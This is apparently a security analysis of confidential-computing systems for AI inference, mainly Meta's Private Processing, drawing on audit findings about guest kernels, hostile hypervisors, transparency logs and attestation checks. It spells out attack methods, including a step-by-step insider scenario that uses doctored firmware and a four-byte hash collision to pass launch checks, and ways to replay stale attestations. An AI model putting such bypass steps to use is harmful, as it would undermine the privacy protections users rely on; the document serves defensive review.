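A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a device. Developers wrote most Linux drivers when the device was a physical component in the same machine, and they had little reason to expect it to return malicious data. In a CVM, the hypervisor supplies most devices, and a hostile hypervisor can make them return any value. If a driver uses such a value as a length or an address without checking it, the hypervisor may be able to corrupt memory that it cannot access directly.

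When the hypervisor presented a virtual network card to Meta's guest, the guest automatically detected and enabled it, although it did not need one. The card had no IP address but could still send raw network packets, and the auditors' output showed that it had already sent 67,536 of them, or 10.7 megabytes. Bakos Lang and colleagues listed this among their three most notable findings because an attacker could have used the card to carry data out of the guest or to attack the card's driver.

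Meta added rules that prevent the guest from creating such network interfaces. Such rules act after the kernel has detected a device, so removing the driver gives better protection. The auditors also advised Meta to ensure the hypervisor could not add other unexpected devices, such as USB devices.

Trail of Bits also found that the guest exposed unnecessary input/output ports, which are numbered channels through which a processor exchanges data with devices (TOB-WAPI-22). These included ports for a keyboard, a serial console, clocks and other devices that a model server doesn't need. The most dangerous ports belonged to fw_cfg, which the QEMU hypervisor uses to pass settings and files to a guest, and which can also carry hostile ACPI tables.

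To demonstrate the attack, the auditors gave the hypervisor a file and ran a small program in the guest that fetched it through fw_cfg and wrote its contents to a memory address they had chosen. This was a simulation, since a real attacker would not have such a program in the guest and would have to modify the hypervisor to intercept the guest's own requests. Hess and colleagues rated both the severity and the difficulty as medium. Meta changed the kernel to allow only a fixed list of ports, which includes the serial console only in debug mode. The auditors had also suggested building the initial file system and the command line into the kernel, so that the guest would have less need to fetch files through fw_cfg.

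Appendix E of the audit describes a more systematic way to find unneeded code. Many optional Linux features are modules, which the kernel can load when it needs them. A code-analysis tool called smatch can mark every place where a driver reads a value that the host controls. The auditors ran it on Meta's kernel and found a module for a Microsemi Switchtec switch, hardware that a CVM did not appear to need. A hostile hypervisor could have announced such a switch to make the guest load the module, and then attacked the module. The tool finds where hostile data can enter but does not show whether the driver handles it safely, so an engineer has to examine each place or remove the driver.

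After removing the drivers they can, developers still need to prevent the host from misusing the rest. Hess and colleagues recommended a list of trusted devices inside the kernel, modelled on Intel's work for TDX guests. The kernel would check each device it discovers against the list and refuse any that is not on it. Most entries would be virtual devices designed for guests, such as the virtual disk. A hostile host can still imitate a listed device, so the drivers for listed devices need the closest review.

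### False interrupts

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and run kernel code called a handler. A device may send one to report that data has arrived, for example. The hypervisor has to deliver interrupts to the guest, and two attacks from 2024 showed that it could deliver false ones.

*Heckler* (2024), by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, exploited an interrupt that old 32-bit programs use to request services from the Linux kernel. The hypervisor triggered this interrupt while an ordinary program was running in the guest. The guest's kernel handled it as a request from that program and put the result in a processor register, overwriting a value the program was using. The researchers could change the outcome of a credential check and get in by triggering the interrupt while the remote-login program OpenSSH or the administration tool sudo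 was performing the check. The attack worked on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

*WeSee* (2024), by several of the same researchers, exploited an exception specific to AMD's technology. The processor raises this exception when a guest attempts an operation that requires the hypervisor's help. The guest's handler then copies the data needed for the operation to the hypervisor and copies the reply back into the guest. The researchers had the hypervisor raise the exception when the guest had not asked for anything, which made the handler copy private data to the hypervisor or write data the attacker chose into the guest. They used this to steal encryption keys from a web server, change the guest's firewall rules and open a command line with root privileges.

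Both attacks exploited handlers in the guest kernel that acted on events the host could fake, so neither had to break the memory encryption. In response, Linux developers disabled 32-bit support in CVMs by default and changed the AMD handler to check that the guest's last instruction could have caused the exception. Bakos Lang and colleagues later found that Meta had compiled 32-bit support into its guest kernel. They recommended removing it, which would leave the interrupt used in *Heckler* with no handler to exploit.

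AMD has also designed modes that restrict which interrupts a hypervisor can deliver, such as Secure AVIC, which lets the guest specify the ones it will accept. These modes address the cause of the problem, whereas each change to a handler blocks only one known attack. The host can still interrupt the guest at awkward moments, because it has to share the processor among its tasks. Tools such as SEV-Step exploit this as a side channel, using frequent interrupts to advance a guest one instruction at a time and observe its memory accesses.

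### Missing Spectre protections

Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. They discard the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in the processor's cache, and an attacker who measures those traces may be able to infer secret data. This is called a Spectre attack. Linux can block the main variants, though doing so slows the machine. Meta's guest kernel was vulnerable to two of them, according to its own status output (TOB-WAPI-25).

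Hess and colleagues considered CVMs especially exposed to Spectre. The guest's encryption libraries relied on the kernel, the compiler and the hardware for protection against it. The auditors did not attempt an attack and rated the finding as informational. Meta added the recommended protections to the kernel's command line, which the host cannot alter without changing the launch digest. Meta also turned off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core and makes it easier for one to spy on the other.

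### How a minimal kernel would fare against the bugs of 2026

The Linux kernel bugs of 2026 are a useful test of how much a minimal kernel can achieve. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine, all with public exploit code, and marks two as actively exploited. Most are local bugs, so the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. In a CVM, an attacker could gain that ability through a flaw in the model server, then use one of these bugs to get root.

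Copy Fail, disclosed on 29 April in *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), shows how such a bug can defeat measurement. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. Through AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code, an attacker can make the kernel write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they are allowed to read. The published 732-byte script uses this to change a program that always runs as root, and it works on essentially all major Linux distributions. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* dates the flaw to 2017 and recommends patching container hosts as soon as possible.

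A kernel bug can let an attacker change the copy of a program in memory without changing the file on disk. Meta's guest checks its main file system with dm-verity, a Linux feature that verifies data as it is read from disk, so a later change in memory would escape the check. The guest would then run the attacker's program even though its launch digest and file system were still correct.

Several other bugs from the same weeks also let an attacker alter the page cache. The Hacker News' *Kernel* page describes Fragnesia, a variant of the earlier Dirty Frag, as the third bug of its kind in two weeks. In DirtyDecrypt, a missing safeguard let a kernel function that decrypts incoming packets change shared data without first making a private copy.

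The table shows which part of the kernel each bug needs. The last column is for a guest that only has to run models, and an actual guest may contain more.

| Bug | Kernel code it needs | What the code is for | Would a minimal CVM kernel contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | algif_aead, part of AF_ALG | Giving programs access to the kernel's encryption | No |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284) and Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | esp4, esp6, rxrpc | Encrypted network tunnels and the AFS network file system | No |
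| DirtyDecrypt (CVE-2026-31635) | rxrpc | The AFS network file system | No |
| PinTheft (CVE-2026-43494) | rds, rds_tcp | Messages between servers in a cluster, mainly for databases | No |
| Packet-filter flaw (CVE-2026-23111) | nf_tables | Firewalls | Only if the guest has its own firewall |
| Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) | epoll | Handling many connections at once | Yes |
| Debugging flaw (CVE-2026-46333) | A permission check in ptrace | Deciding which programs may inspect others | Yes |
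| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM | Running virtual machines | No, but the host's kernel would |

A minimal kernel would have avoided all four of the best-known local bugs (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, DirtyDecrypt and PinTheft). Removing a module also protects against its undiscovered bugs. Intruder's *CVE-2025-39964* (2025) describes another flaw in AF_ALG. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2026-43502* (2026) describes another flaw in the RDS code that PinTheft needs. Even an unpatched guest would have been safe from both flaws if it lacked these modules.

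Meta says that the only additional modules its guest loads are the GPU drivers. This is reassuring, but developers can also build module code into the kernel, and Linux can load some modules automatically when a program asks for the feature. Vulnerable code therefore has to be absent from the image, not just inactive. Researchers can check whether it is, because Meta makes its guest images available to them.

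#### Bugs in code the guest needs

Other bugs were in code that no server can do without, so removing modules would not have helped against them. Practically every modern server program uses epoll, and UW–Madison marks Bad Epoll as actively exploited. The debugging flaw went unnoticed for nine years and let an ordinary user read protected files and run commands as root on several major distributions. An attacker who had broken into the model server could have tried both bugs until the operator installed a patched kernel.

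A flaw from October 2026 was more dangerous because the attacker did not need prior access to the machine. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports an error in Linux's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Anthropic exploited it to run commands as root on servers that used Multipath TCP, an extension for sending one connection over several network paths. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux did not yet have fixes.

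Meta's design should prevent outsiders from exploiting this kind of flaw. Its guest has no network interface and receives all traffic through a VSOCK, a direct channel between host and guest. A small bridge program in the guest receives the data and opens a new local connection to the application, so packets from outside never reach the guest's TCP code in their original form. A compromised program inside the guest could still attack that code locally, so developers would be wise to leave out Multipath TCP too.

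#### Januscape and the host

*Januscape* (Kim, 2026) describes an attack in the opposite direction, from a guest to its host. It uses a flaw in KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, on both Intel and AMD machines. The flaw involves nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. For this, the host keeps a shadow copy of the tables that record where the guest's memory is. By manipulating its own memory tables, a guest could make the host keep using part of this copy after releasing it, and so corrupt the host kernel's memory.

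Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* page notes that the attacker needs privileged access inside the guest, and that turning off nested virtualization prevents the attack. According to Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available*, the public exploit crashes the host, although some reports claim there is also an exploit that takes it over fully. The fix must go into the host's kernel, so a guest's owner has to wait for the cloud provider to install it.

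A guest that runs AI models doesn't need nested virtualization, and Meta's CVMs run on dedicated hosts where the company can switch it off. The danger is greater on a public cloud, where a stranger may rent an ordinary virtual machine on the same server as a CVM. A stranger who escaped to the host would still find the CVM's memory encrypted, but could supply it with false devices, interrupts and files. Under the threat model, only insiders could do this. A TEE also does little to protect the host from the guest, so an attacker who has taken over one CVM could try to break out and attack its neighbours from the host.

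### Making the guest harder to break

Removing code is the most reliable defence, but the remaining code can also be made harder to exploit. Bakos Lang and colleagues compared Meta's kernel with the recommendations of the Kernel Self-Protection Project, a group that develops defences for Linux, and found that many of the recommended settings were switched off. Some of these would have placed the kernel's code and data at random addresses, erased memory before and after use, and restarted the machine immediately after certain errors. Others would have made the kernel accept only signed modules and prevented programs from accessing physical memory directly. Meta applied the recommendations during the audit.

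Such settings make an exploit less reliable but rarely remove the bug. A failed attempt becomes more likely to crash the machine than to give the attacker control. How much they help also depends on the bug. Copy Fail was a logic error that gave the same result every time and did not require the attacker to guess an address, so randomising memory would have made little difference.

#### Containers

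A container gives an application its own files and restricts what it can see and reach on the rest of the system. In Meta's guest, each service runs in a container based on LXC, a Linux framework. Hess and colleagues had preferred LXC to Boxman, Meta's internal alternative, because LXC offered more security settings. They also advised Meta to filter the requests that containers can make to the kernel and to block connections that containers start.

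This defence is limited because all containers in a guest share one kernel. Any kernel bug that the application can reach may therefore let an attacker escape the container. The packet-filter flaw in the table, caused by a single wrong character, allowed this kind of escape. Attackers could reach the faulty code through user namespaces, a feature that lets an ordinary account act as root inside a private sandbox. Linux uses namespaces to build containers, so an isolation feature can expose more of the kernel to attack. Hess and colleagues concluded that isolation settings would not stop every method of escape.

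#### Restarts and separate machines

Frequent restarts limit how long an attacker can stay. Meta regularly reboots its CVMs and starts new ones for each software version. The guest keeps no permanent storage, so a reboot should remove any code the attacker has added. The processor also creates a new memory encryption key at each start, which makes old copies of the encrypted memory useless. But an attacker can return through the same bug if the new guest runs the same kernel, so deploying a patched kernel quickly is as important as restarting often.

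Apple combines short lifetimes with further separation in the version of PCC that runs in Google's data centres. A dedicated process does the first parsing of incoming data, so a flaw in that code does not immediately give access to the rest of the system. PCC also replaces the shared inference software after a short time. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate CVM that receives no outside input, so a kernel bug in the machine that runs the model should not reveal them, although the same bug would do so in Meta's guest. The bug would still expose the requests that the machine was processing at the time.

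#### Treating the host as part of the TCB

Apple counts the host's software on Google Cloud as part of the TCB. A larger TCB normally means more code that can fail, but Apple still uses TDX to keep the host out of the guest's memory, and its ban on privileged staff access also covers the host. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the CVM, including side channels.

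This approach helps because false interrupts, hostile devices and file tampering all require control of the host, and they become harder if an operator cannot quietly replace the host's software. Researchers can also search the published software for flaws like Januscape. But a published hypervisor can still have bugs, and the host adds a lot of code for outsiders to examine.

Meta also protects its hosts, although the phone can't verify through Meta's attestation what software they run. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an in-house system that restricts what each program on the host can access. It can also check the signatures of programs and configuration files. Like Meta's host monitoring, this system protects better against a single rogue engineer than against Meta itself.

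### What hardening cannot rule out

Even the smallest useful guest needs memory management, a scheduler, some form of networking and drivers for the devices it uses. For an AI service, the GPU driver is the hardest to avoid. It is a large body of code that runs in the guest's kernel and communicates with the GPU through the host's machine. Encryption protects that connection, and the guest verifies the GPU before using it, but the driver can still have bugs. Trail of Bits did not examine NVIDIA's drivers or firmware, so its audit is no evidence that the one group of modules Meta kept is secure.

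Kernel bugs are also being discovered faster. Researchers found Copy Fail with AI-assisted analysis, according to the University of Toronto. In July, *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another flaw found with AI, in the code that schedules network traffic, that gave an attacker root. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix bugs first. But for a confidential service, each discovery also shows that every earlier guest with the affected code was vulnerable while its attestation was valid.

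## How is measured software inspected, patched and withdrawn?

When someone finds a kernel bug, the operator has to build a corrected image, move every machine to it and make phones reject the old image. Outsiders can help find such bugs only if they can examine the image itself, because nobody can reconstruct software from its measurement.

Hess and colleagues judged Meta by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present in a guest for a time, as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually.

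### What the operators publish

Apple makes the broadest promise, which is to publish the image of every production build of PCC, including the operating system, applications and all relevant executables, so that researchers can compare it with the measurements in the log. Apple says it will publish each image within 90 days of the log entry or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. It also sometimes releases some security-critical source code. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can use Apple's Virtual Research Environment on a Mac to inspect releases and verify the consistency of the log.

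Apple promises to publish all binaries for the servers in Google's data centres too. It says participants in its bug bounty programme will also get access to live machines in a research mode. Apple said it would give details of that programme later in 2026.

Meta divides the artifacts it logs into auditable and private ones. Binaries, revocation lists and the identities of authorised hosts are auditable. Meta releases these to "eligible researchers", who can also run the binaries in conditions close to production. This seems narrower than the plan Hess and colleagues described in 2025, which was to publish the guest images widely.

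Models and system prompts are private. In 2025, outside companies could review them under non-disclosure agreements but had no access to production systems or users' data. The October 2026 white paper says that Meta maintains private artifacts internally and that they include no code. It is unclear how this rule applies to some of the log's namespaces. One namespace holds a cache for the software that runs the language model, and such caches often contain compiled GPU code. Under Meta's rule, a cache that contains code should be auditable.

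Google had published the least when NCC Group completed its audit in November 2025. It recorded each application binary's digest in a public ledger before the binary served traffic, but had not yet made the binaries available for inspection. Anderson and colleagues found that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check the binaries, so only Google and people it gave access to could tell whether a component had been compromised. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of the code and binaries available.

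The procedure for auditors also did not explain how to validate the keys that sign approved binaries, so a binary signed with a malicious key would have passed. Some binaries might depend on configuration packages that the ledger didn't track.

Google identified each set of signing keys by joining three text values with spaces and hashing the result. If the values can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". The auditors thought the impact was minimal, but Meta made a similar mistake when it left file names out of its folder digests.

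| | Apple | Meta | Google (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Images of every production build and some source code | Guest and container images, for eligible researchers | Digests only, unless Google grants access |
| When | Within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if updates are available | After any embargo, typically within 90 days | Before the binary serves traffic |
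| What checks the measurement before a server can read a request | The phone | The phone | Google's internal system, Borg Prime |

### Reproducible builds and the four-byte check

A published image still gives researchers only machine code, which is much harder to read than source code. Source code helps only if they can show that the image was built from it. A reproducible build makes this possible, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ, for example because the compiler inserts the date. Even a tiny difference changes the hash completely, so a researcher cannot tell a harmless date from a backdoor by comparing hashes.

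Meta's images were not reproducible when Hess and colleagues examined them (TOB-WAPI-18). The guest contained a custom version of CentOS Linux with public packages and programs that Meta had compiled itself. Changing one instruction in one program could have been enough to create a backdoor. Someone at Meta compiled the guest's firmware by hand, and the deployment system fetched it from an internal storage bucket. A single developer could have replaced that file without review and without leaving a lasting record. The auditors rated the finding high severity and medium difficulty, and thought even Meta's security engineers would have been unlikely to discover such a change.

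Their scenario uses the doctored firmware described earlier, which compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash:

1. A developer includes the doctored firmware in a legitimate update.
2. Meta approves the update and the new launch digest enters the log. Tests reveal nothing, because the genuine files still match.
3. The developer searches for a malicious initial file system whose hash starts with the same 4 bytes as the genuine one.
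4. The developer starts a guest with the genuine hash in measured memory, but gives the firmware the malicious file. The launch digest matches the log, the firmware accepts the file, and the developer has root access.

Four bytes are 32 bits, which have 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. A good hash function makes each value equally likely, so each candidate file has a 1 in 2³² chance of matching. On average, the developer needs 2³² attempts. The chance of at least one match after n attempts is:

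1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n / 2³²)

The chance of a match reaches 50% after about 3 billion attempts, 63% after 2³² attempts and 99% after about 20 billion. Each attempt takes little computation if the developer changes only a few unused bytes near the end of the file, because the computer can reuse its work on everything before them. At ten million attempts a second, 2³² attempts take about seven minutes. Matching all 32 bytes would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts on average, or more than 10⁶² years at the same speed.

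The search is even shorter if the developer also prepares the genuine file. With 65,536 harmless versions and 65,536 malicious ones, there are 2³² possible pairs, and on average one pair will have hashes with the same first 4 bytes. The developer then submits the harmless file from that pair for approval.

Meta responded with automatic build pipelines that record where each binary came from. It now either builds binaries from version-controlled source or lists their expected hashes in version-controlled files. The switch to vLLM also made more of the source public. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as partly resolved because outsiders still could not reproduce the full images. The new controls help Meta catch a rogue developer, but an outside researcher still has to trust Meta's build system or analyse the machine code.

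Other designs start from public source code. Tinfoil, which offers confidential AI services, says it uses transparency logs to connect its measurements to open-source code. Its documentation still lists pinning a particular release and checking freshness as beta features.

### What kind of log Meta uses

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree to show that nobody has altered their history. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an old entry changes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in the tree by supplying the hashes along its path to the root, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log.

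Meta's log at Cloudflare has no such tree. Meta's white paper describes the log in a footnote as "a simple log maintained by a third party". Cloudflare gives each entry a timestamp and a sequence number, called an epoch, and signs the entry. Researchers can fetch the latest epochs directly from Cloudflare.

The weakness is that nothing links one epoch to the next (TOB-WAPI-27). Suppose Cloudflare gives one researcher a digest for epoch 500 and later gives another researcher a different one. Both signatures are valid, and the researchers would discover the discrepancy only if they compared that epoch, so they have to compare the entire history to be sure of catching any discrepancy. If Cloudflare signs each new revocation list, which Meta publishes every three hours, that namespace alone adds 2,920 entries a year.

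Hess and colleagues proposed including the previous digest in each new one:

digest(X + 1) = H( digest(X) ‖ new entry )

Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know that they had the same history. They would still have to compare digests, because Cloudflare could maintain two separate chains, but one comparison would be enough. For the longer term, the auditors recommended a Merkle tree.

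They rated the finding as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the threat model. Meta replied that an attack would require both companies to take part, and that future versions would allow cryptographic verification instead of trust in a third party. The October 2026 white paper still describes the simple log.

WhatsApp users can now help with the comparison by turning on and exporting reports that record the attestation, Cloudflare's signature, its timestamp and the epoch for each request. A researcher who collected these reports could look for entries missing from the public log. But the reports are off by default, so they can expose an attack only on someone who turned them on beforehand.

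### Log checks that failed

A sound log is of little use if the phone or the guest checks it badly. Hess and colleagues found three such errors.

Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs, and each proof named its log in the namespace field. The phone and the guests verified Cloudflare's signature but ignored this field (TOB-WAPI-20). An engineer could therefore have entered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log with few access controls and directed users' requests to that image, and the phone would have accepted the proof. This would have defeated the log's main purpose, because researchers watching the production log would never have seen the image. The auditors rated the flaw high severity and medium difficulty.

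Because of the same omission, the orchestrator could have asked for the machine that checks summaries and reached a genuine machine that writes them. Meta fixed the more serious problem by giving clients a list of trusted namespaces, but at the time of the fix review, a client still accepted any namespace on the list for any connection. Meta's 2026 design has a separate policy for each service, and the phone accepts only the front-end's namespace for the guest image.

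The second error was that proofs never expired (TOB-WAPI-21). In a rollback attack, an insider could have started an old guest image months after Meta had patched a flaw in it. The old image's proof would still have been valid, so the phone would have sent messages to a machine with a publicly known vulnerability. Meta gave each type of artifact a fixed lifetime, which was three weeks for guest images. The auditors had suggested 24 hours, with Meta republishing every current artifact daily.

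The third error was the silent failure mentioned earlier, in the start-up check of models and prompts, which Meta has since fixed (TOB-WAPI-23). Meta's developers had scheduled the check to run before the main service, but on Linux that setting controls only the order, so the service started whether or not the check succeeded. The developers had also written a line to make the service depend on the check, but the tool that built the guest image did not process it. When the auditors altered an artifact, the check printed an error, but the service ran anyway and the user saw no sign of the problem. Hess and colleagues also recommended tests that alter each type of artifact and confirm that the guest or the client refuses it. Tests with only valid artifacts would not have revealed any of these three errors.

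### From a security fix to the whole fleet

Suppose Linux developers release a fix for a kernel bug of the kind described in the previous section. Meta's white paper implies the following sequence:

1. Meta builds a new base image with the corrected kernel. Its launch digest differs from the old one.
2. Meta archives the image for researchers and submits the digest to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log and returns a signed, timestamped proof, which Meta stores with the image.
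4. Meta starts new CVMs from the image, directs new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones.
5. Meta releases the image to researchers, unless an embargo applies.
6. The old image's proof expires, or Meta adds the image to the revocation list.

The phone needs no update during this process because it holds only Cloudflare's public key and rules about namespaces and expiry, not a list of approved digests. It accepts the new image as soon as the proof exists. The application container, models and prompts keep their existing log entries.

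Meta releases base images weekly to include the latest kernel updates. A fix that waited for the next regular release could take up to seven days to enter an image, plus the time for testing and rollout. Meta can't shorten this period by revoking the vulnerable image first, because phones would then reject every machine still running it. If a flaw weakens the service's guarantees and no fix will be available soon, Meta says it will consider disabling Private Processing.

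### How long a hostile host can offer an old image

Without revocation, a hostile host can ignore the rollout and keep starting the old image until its proof expires. Meta's October 2026 paper gives the lifetime of base images only as a matter of weeks. If that lifetime is still the three weeks that Hess and colleagues reported, and Meta releases a new image every seven days, the old proof has about 14 days left when the new image appears.

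This limit assumes an insider cannot get a new signature for the old image. Meta says Cloudflare ensures submitted artifacts are unique, which should prevent anyone from resubmitting the same digest.

Revocation is faster. Meta publishes one revocation list for all artifacts every 3 hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours. The guest includes the list in its attestation, and the phone checks that the list is current and that the guest's software isn't on it. But the guest gets the list from its host, and a hostile host can keep supplying an earlier one. In the following example, Cloudflare signs each list when Meta publishes it.

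| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | Meta publishes a list that does not include the old image |
| Monday, 12:05 | Meta decides to revoke the old image |
| Monday, 15:00 | Meta publishes a list that includes it |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | The signature on Monday's 12:00 list expires, and phones refuse the old image |

The hostile host can keep offering the old image for 21 hours after the new list is published, which is almost 24 hours after Meta's decision. If Meta had decided just before 15:00, that would have been only 21 hours after the decision. An honest host could stop offering the old image within about three hours. Elsewhere, the white paper says that guests refresh their lists daily, so even honest machines may be slower, but the 24-hour limit applies in either case.

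Making signatures valid for only 6 hours would limit the hostile host's window to 6 hours after Meta's decision. It would also make the service less reliable. Phones refuse to connect without a valid list, so an interruption in publishing or signing the list could stop the whole service after a few hours instead of a day.

These limits take effect only when Meta acts. Until Meta learns of a bug, an attacker who knows of it can exploit it on fully approved machines, and each weekly release replaces one vulnerable image with another. Meta also decides what goes on the revocation list.

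### Why the guest needs trusted time

Expiry works only if whoever checks a proof knows the date. The phone uses its own clock to check the orchestrator. The orchestrator, which checks the GPU machines, runs in a virtual machine, and a virtual machine ordinarily gets the time from its host. A hostile host could set the clock back by a month, and the orchestrator would accept expired proofs and old revocation lists.

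Meta's 2026 design gives the guest two sources of time that the host should not be able to falsify. When it starts, the guest gets the date through Network Time Security, a protocol that authenticates a time server's reply. It then tracks elapsed time with Secure TSC, an AMD processor feature that counts time without influence from the hypervisor.

The phone also sends its own time with each request, and the service uses whichever time is later. Suppose a host has somehow set the guest's clock to 1 March, while the phone sends 20 March. The guest uses 20 March and rejects a GPU machine whose proof expired on 15 March. This is safe because a fast clock can make the guest reject a valid proof but cannot make it accept an expired one. A user who sends a false future date should only make their own request fail. However, a phone whose clock is slow may accept an orchestrator with an expired proof.

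Google's design has a similar dependency, according to Anderson and colleagues. Its servers prove their identity with time-limited tokens and get the date from an internal time service that uses cryptography to protect against forged messages.

### Old libraries in an approved image

Meta's guests contained outdated versions of two encryption libraries, Mbed TLS and OpenSSL, with several publicly known flaws (TOB-WAPI-24). One flaw in each library could let an attacker learn about a private key by measuring how long an operation takes. Neither flaw affected functions that the guests used directly, and Hess and colleagues found no known flaw that would expose keys or user data. They rated the finding informational.

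Meta updated Mbed TLS but kept its version of OpenSSL, explaining that the latest version was significantly slower and that it saw no practical way to exploit the flaw. That decision is reasonable for an ordinary server, but a CVM is more exposed because the attacker may control the host and can take very precise measurements. The auditors warned that a company-wide patching programme may give such flaws a low priority, and advised Meta to set separate rules for its CVMs.

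Meta now says it continuously checks its software dependencies against several sources of vulnerability reports. Researchers with access to an image can look for outdated libraries themselves, which they cannot do with an ordinary cloud service.

### Embargoes and delayed publication

Installing security fixes quickly can make it unsafe to publish the patched software right away. Software and hardware vendors often share a fix with large customers before they announce it, on condition that the customers keep it secret. Meta installs such fixes as soon as possible. If it also published the new software image immediately, attackers could compare it with the previous one, work out the flaw and exploit it against companies that did not yet have the fix. Meta therefore withholds the image until the embargo ends. It says embargoes typically last up to 90 days but can be longer.

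Meta would release about 13 weekly images in 90 days. If each expires after three weeks, most will have gone out of use before researchers can examine any of them. A malicious insider could therefore add a backdoor during an embargo. The insider would still risk discovery later, because the log preserves the digest and Meta would eventually have to produce a matching file or explain why it could not. That risk may deter an employee, but it does not protect the people whose messages passed through the machine in the meantime.

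Apple's rule also allows a delay between the log entry and publication, but limits it to 90 days. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a fixed maximum too. They also recommended that, if an embargo prevented timely release, Meta hire an independent security firm to examine the changes and publish its conclusions. The firm could confirm that an image contained no backdoor without revealing the flaw that the update fixed. In its October 2026 paper, Meta sets no fixed maximum and says it will follow the terms of each embargo.

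## What can a valid attestation fail to prove?

A transparency log covers only software, so finding a launch digest in the log doesn't verify the hardware running that software. The chip's signed statement, the attestation report, can have a genuine AMD signature and an approved launch digest even if an attacker produced it weeks ago on a chip that had broken firmware and never belonged to Meta. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app and Meta's guests omitted several checks that would have exposed such a report. Four of the audit's eight high-severity findings were missing checks of this kind.

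| What the client has to establish | Finding | Severity | Difficulty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip signed the report for this session | TOB-WAPI-7 | High | High | Resolved |
| The chip's firmware is up to date | TOB-WAPI-8 | High | High | Resolved |
| The chip's optional protections were on | TOB-WAPI-9 | Informational | High | Partly resolved |
| The chip belongs to Meta | TOB-WAPI-10 | High | Medium | Partly resolved |
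| The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | TOB-WAPI-28 | High | Medium | Resolved |

### An old report and a stolen key

The hash of the guest's public key ties the report to that guest but doesn't show when the chip signed it. In protocols of this type, the client therefore usually sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip includes it in the report. The report must be new because the client has only just chosen the number.

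Meta's version had no nonce when the auditors examined it, so a guest could present the same certificate and report to any number of phones. An attacker who broke into one guest and copied its private key could have impersonated the service from then on with ordinary hardware and no further access to the chip.

The missing nonce made difficult attacks much more worthwhile. Tampering with a chip's power supply or memory is often unreliable and may crash the machine many times, and some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures to reveal a key. An insider could hardly do this unnoticed in a working data centre, but one success in a private workshop would have been enough. Trail of Bits contrasts this with stealing a TLS session key, which usually exposes a single session.

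Meta now includes in every report the TLS client random, a random value that the phone sends at the start of each connection. The phone rejects a report that contains a different value. Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the handshake transcript, the record of all the messages that set up the connection.

The difference matters if an attacker between the phone and the guest has the guest's private key. The attacker could open a separate connection to the guest, send the phone's random value, and pass the new report back to the phone, where the value would match. If the report were tied to the transcript, the phone would reject it, because a transcript also contains each connection's temporary keys and the two transcripts would differ. The remaining risk is small because Meta's guests now create a new key pair for each session, so the attacker would have to steal the key while the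 phone was connecting.

### A patch level that the firmware can falsify

AMD sometimes finds flaws in the firmware of the security processor that signs the reports. Each fix raises the chip's patch level, which changes its signing key, the VCEK. Firmware at one level can derive the keys for lower levels but not for higher ones, so a chip with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign with an up-to-date key.

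The phone can read the patch level in the report, where the firmware writes it, or in the certificate for the VCEK, where AMD writes it. Meta's app checked only the report, where compromised firmware can write any patch level. The following example uses simplified level numbers.

| | Patched chip | Old chip with malicious firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level in the report | 4 | 4 |
| Key that signs the report | VCEK for level 4 | VCEK for level 1 |
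| Patch level in AMD's certificate | 4 | 1 |
| Phone that reads only the report | Accepts | Accepts |
| Phone that compares the report with the certificate | Accepts | Refuses |

An attacker could have used a known flaw from 2021 (CVE-2021-26335) to load malicious firmware onto an old chip. Meta's clients now compare the certificate with the patch levels of the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode.

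According to Trail of Bits, the minimum acceptable levels are in the app's source code, so raising them requires an app update, while releasing a new guest image does not. Meta also has to patch its own servers first, or updated phones would not connect to them. Until a user installs the update, their app still accepts chips at the old level.

The check fails if an attacker can obtain keys for higher patch levels, which researchers have done on AMD's Milan (Zen 3) processors. They briefly disturbed the chip's voltage to defeat the security processor's bootloader, which gave them VCEKs for any patch level. Hess and colleagues warn that such an attack can reveal the keys for future levels too. AMD can't repair an affected chip with a firmware update, so the phone also needs to identify the chip.

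### A chip from anywhere

Anyone can buy an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, and the certificates for all such chips lead back to AMD's root keys. The WhatsApp app checked that a certificate came from AMD but not that the chip belonged to Meta, so a key from any compromised chip would have been enough to pass the check.

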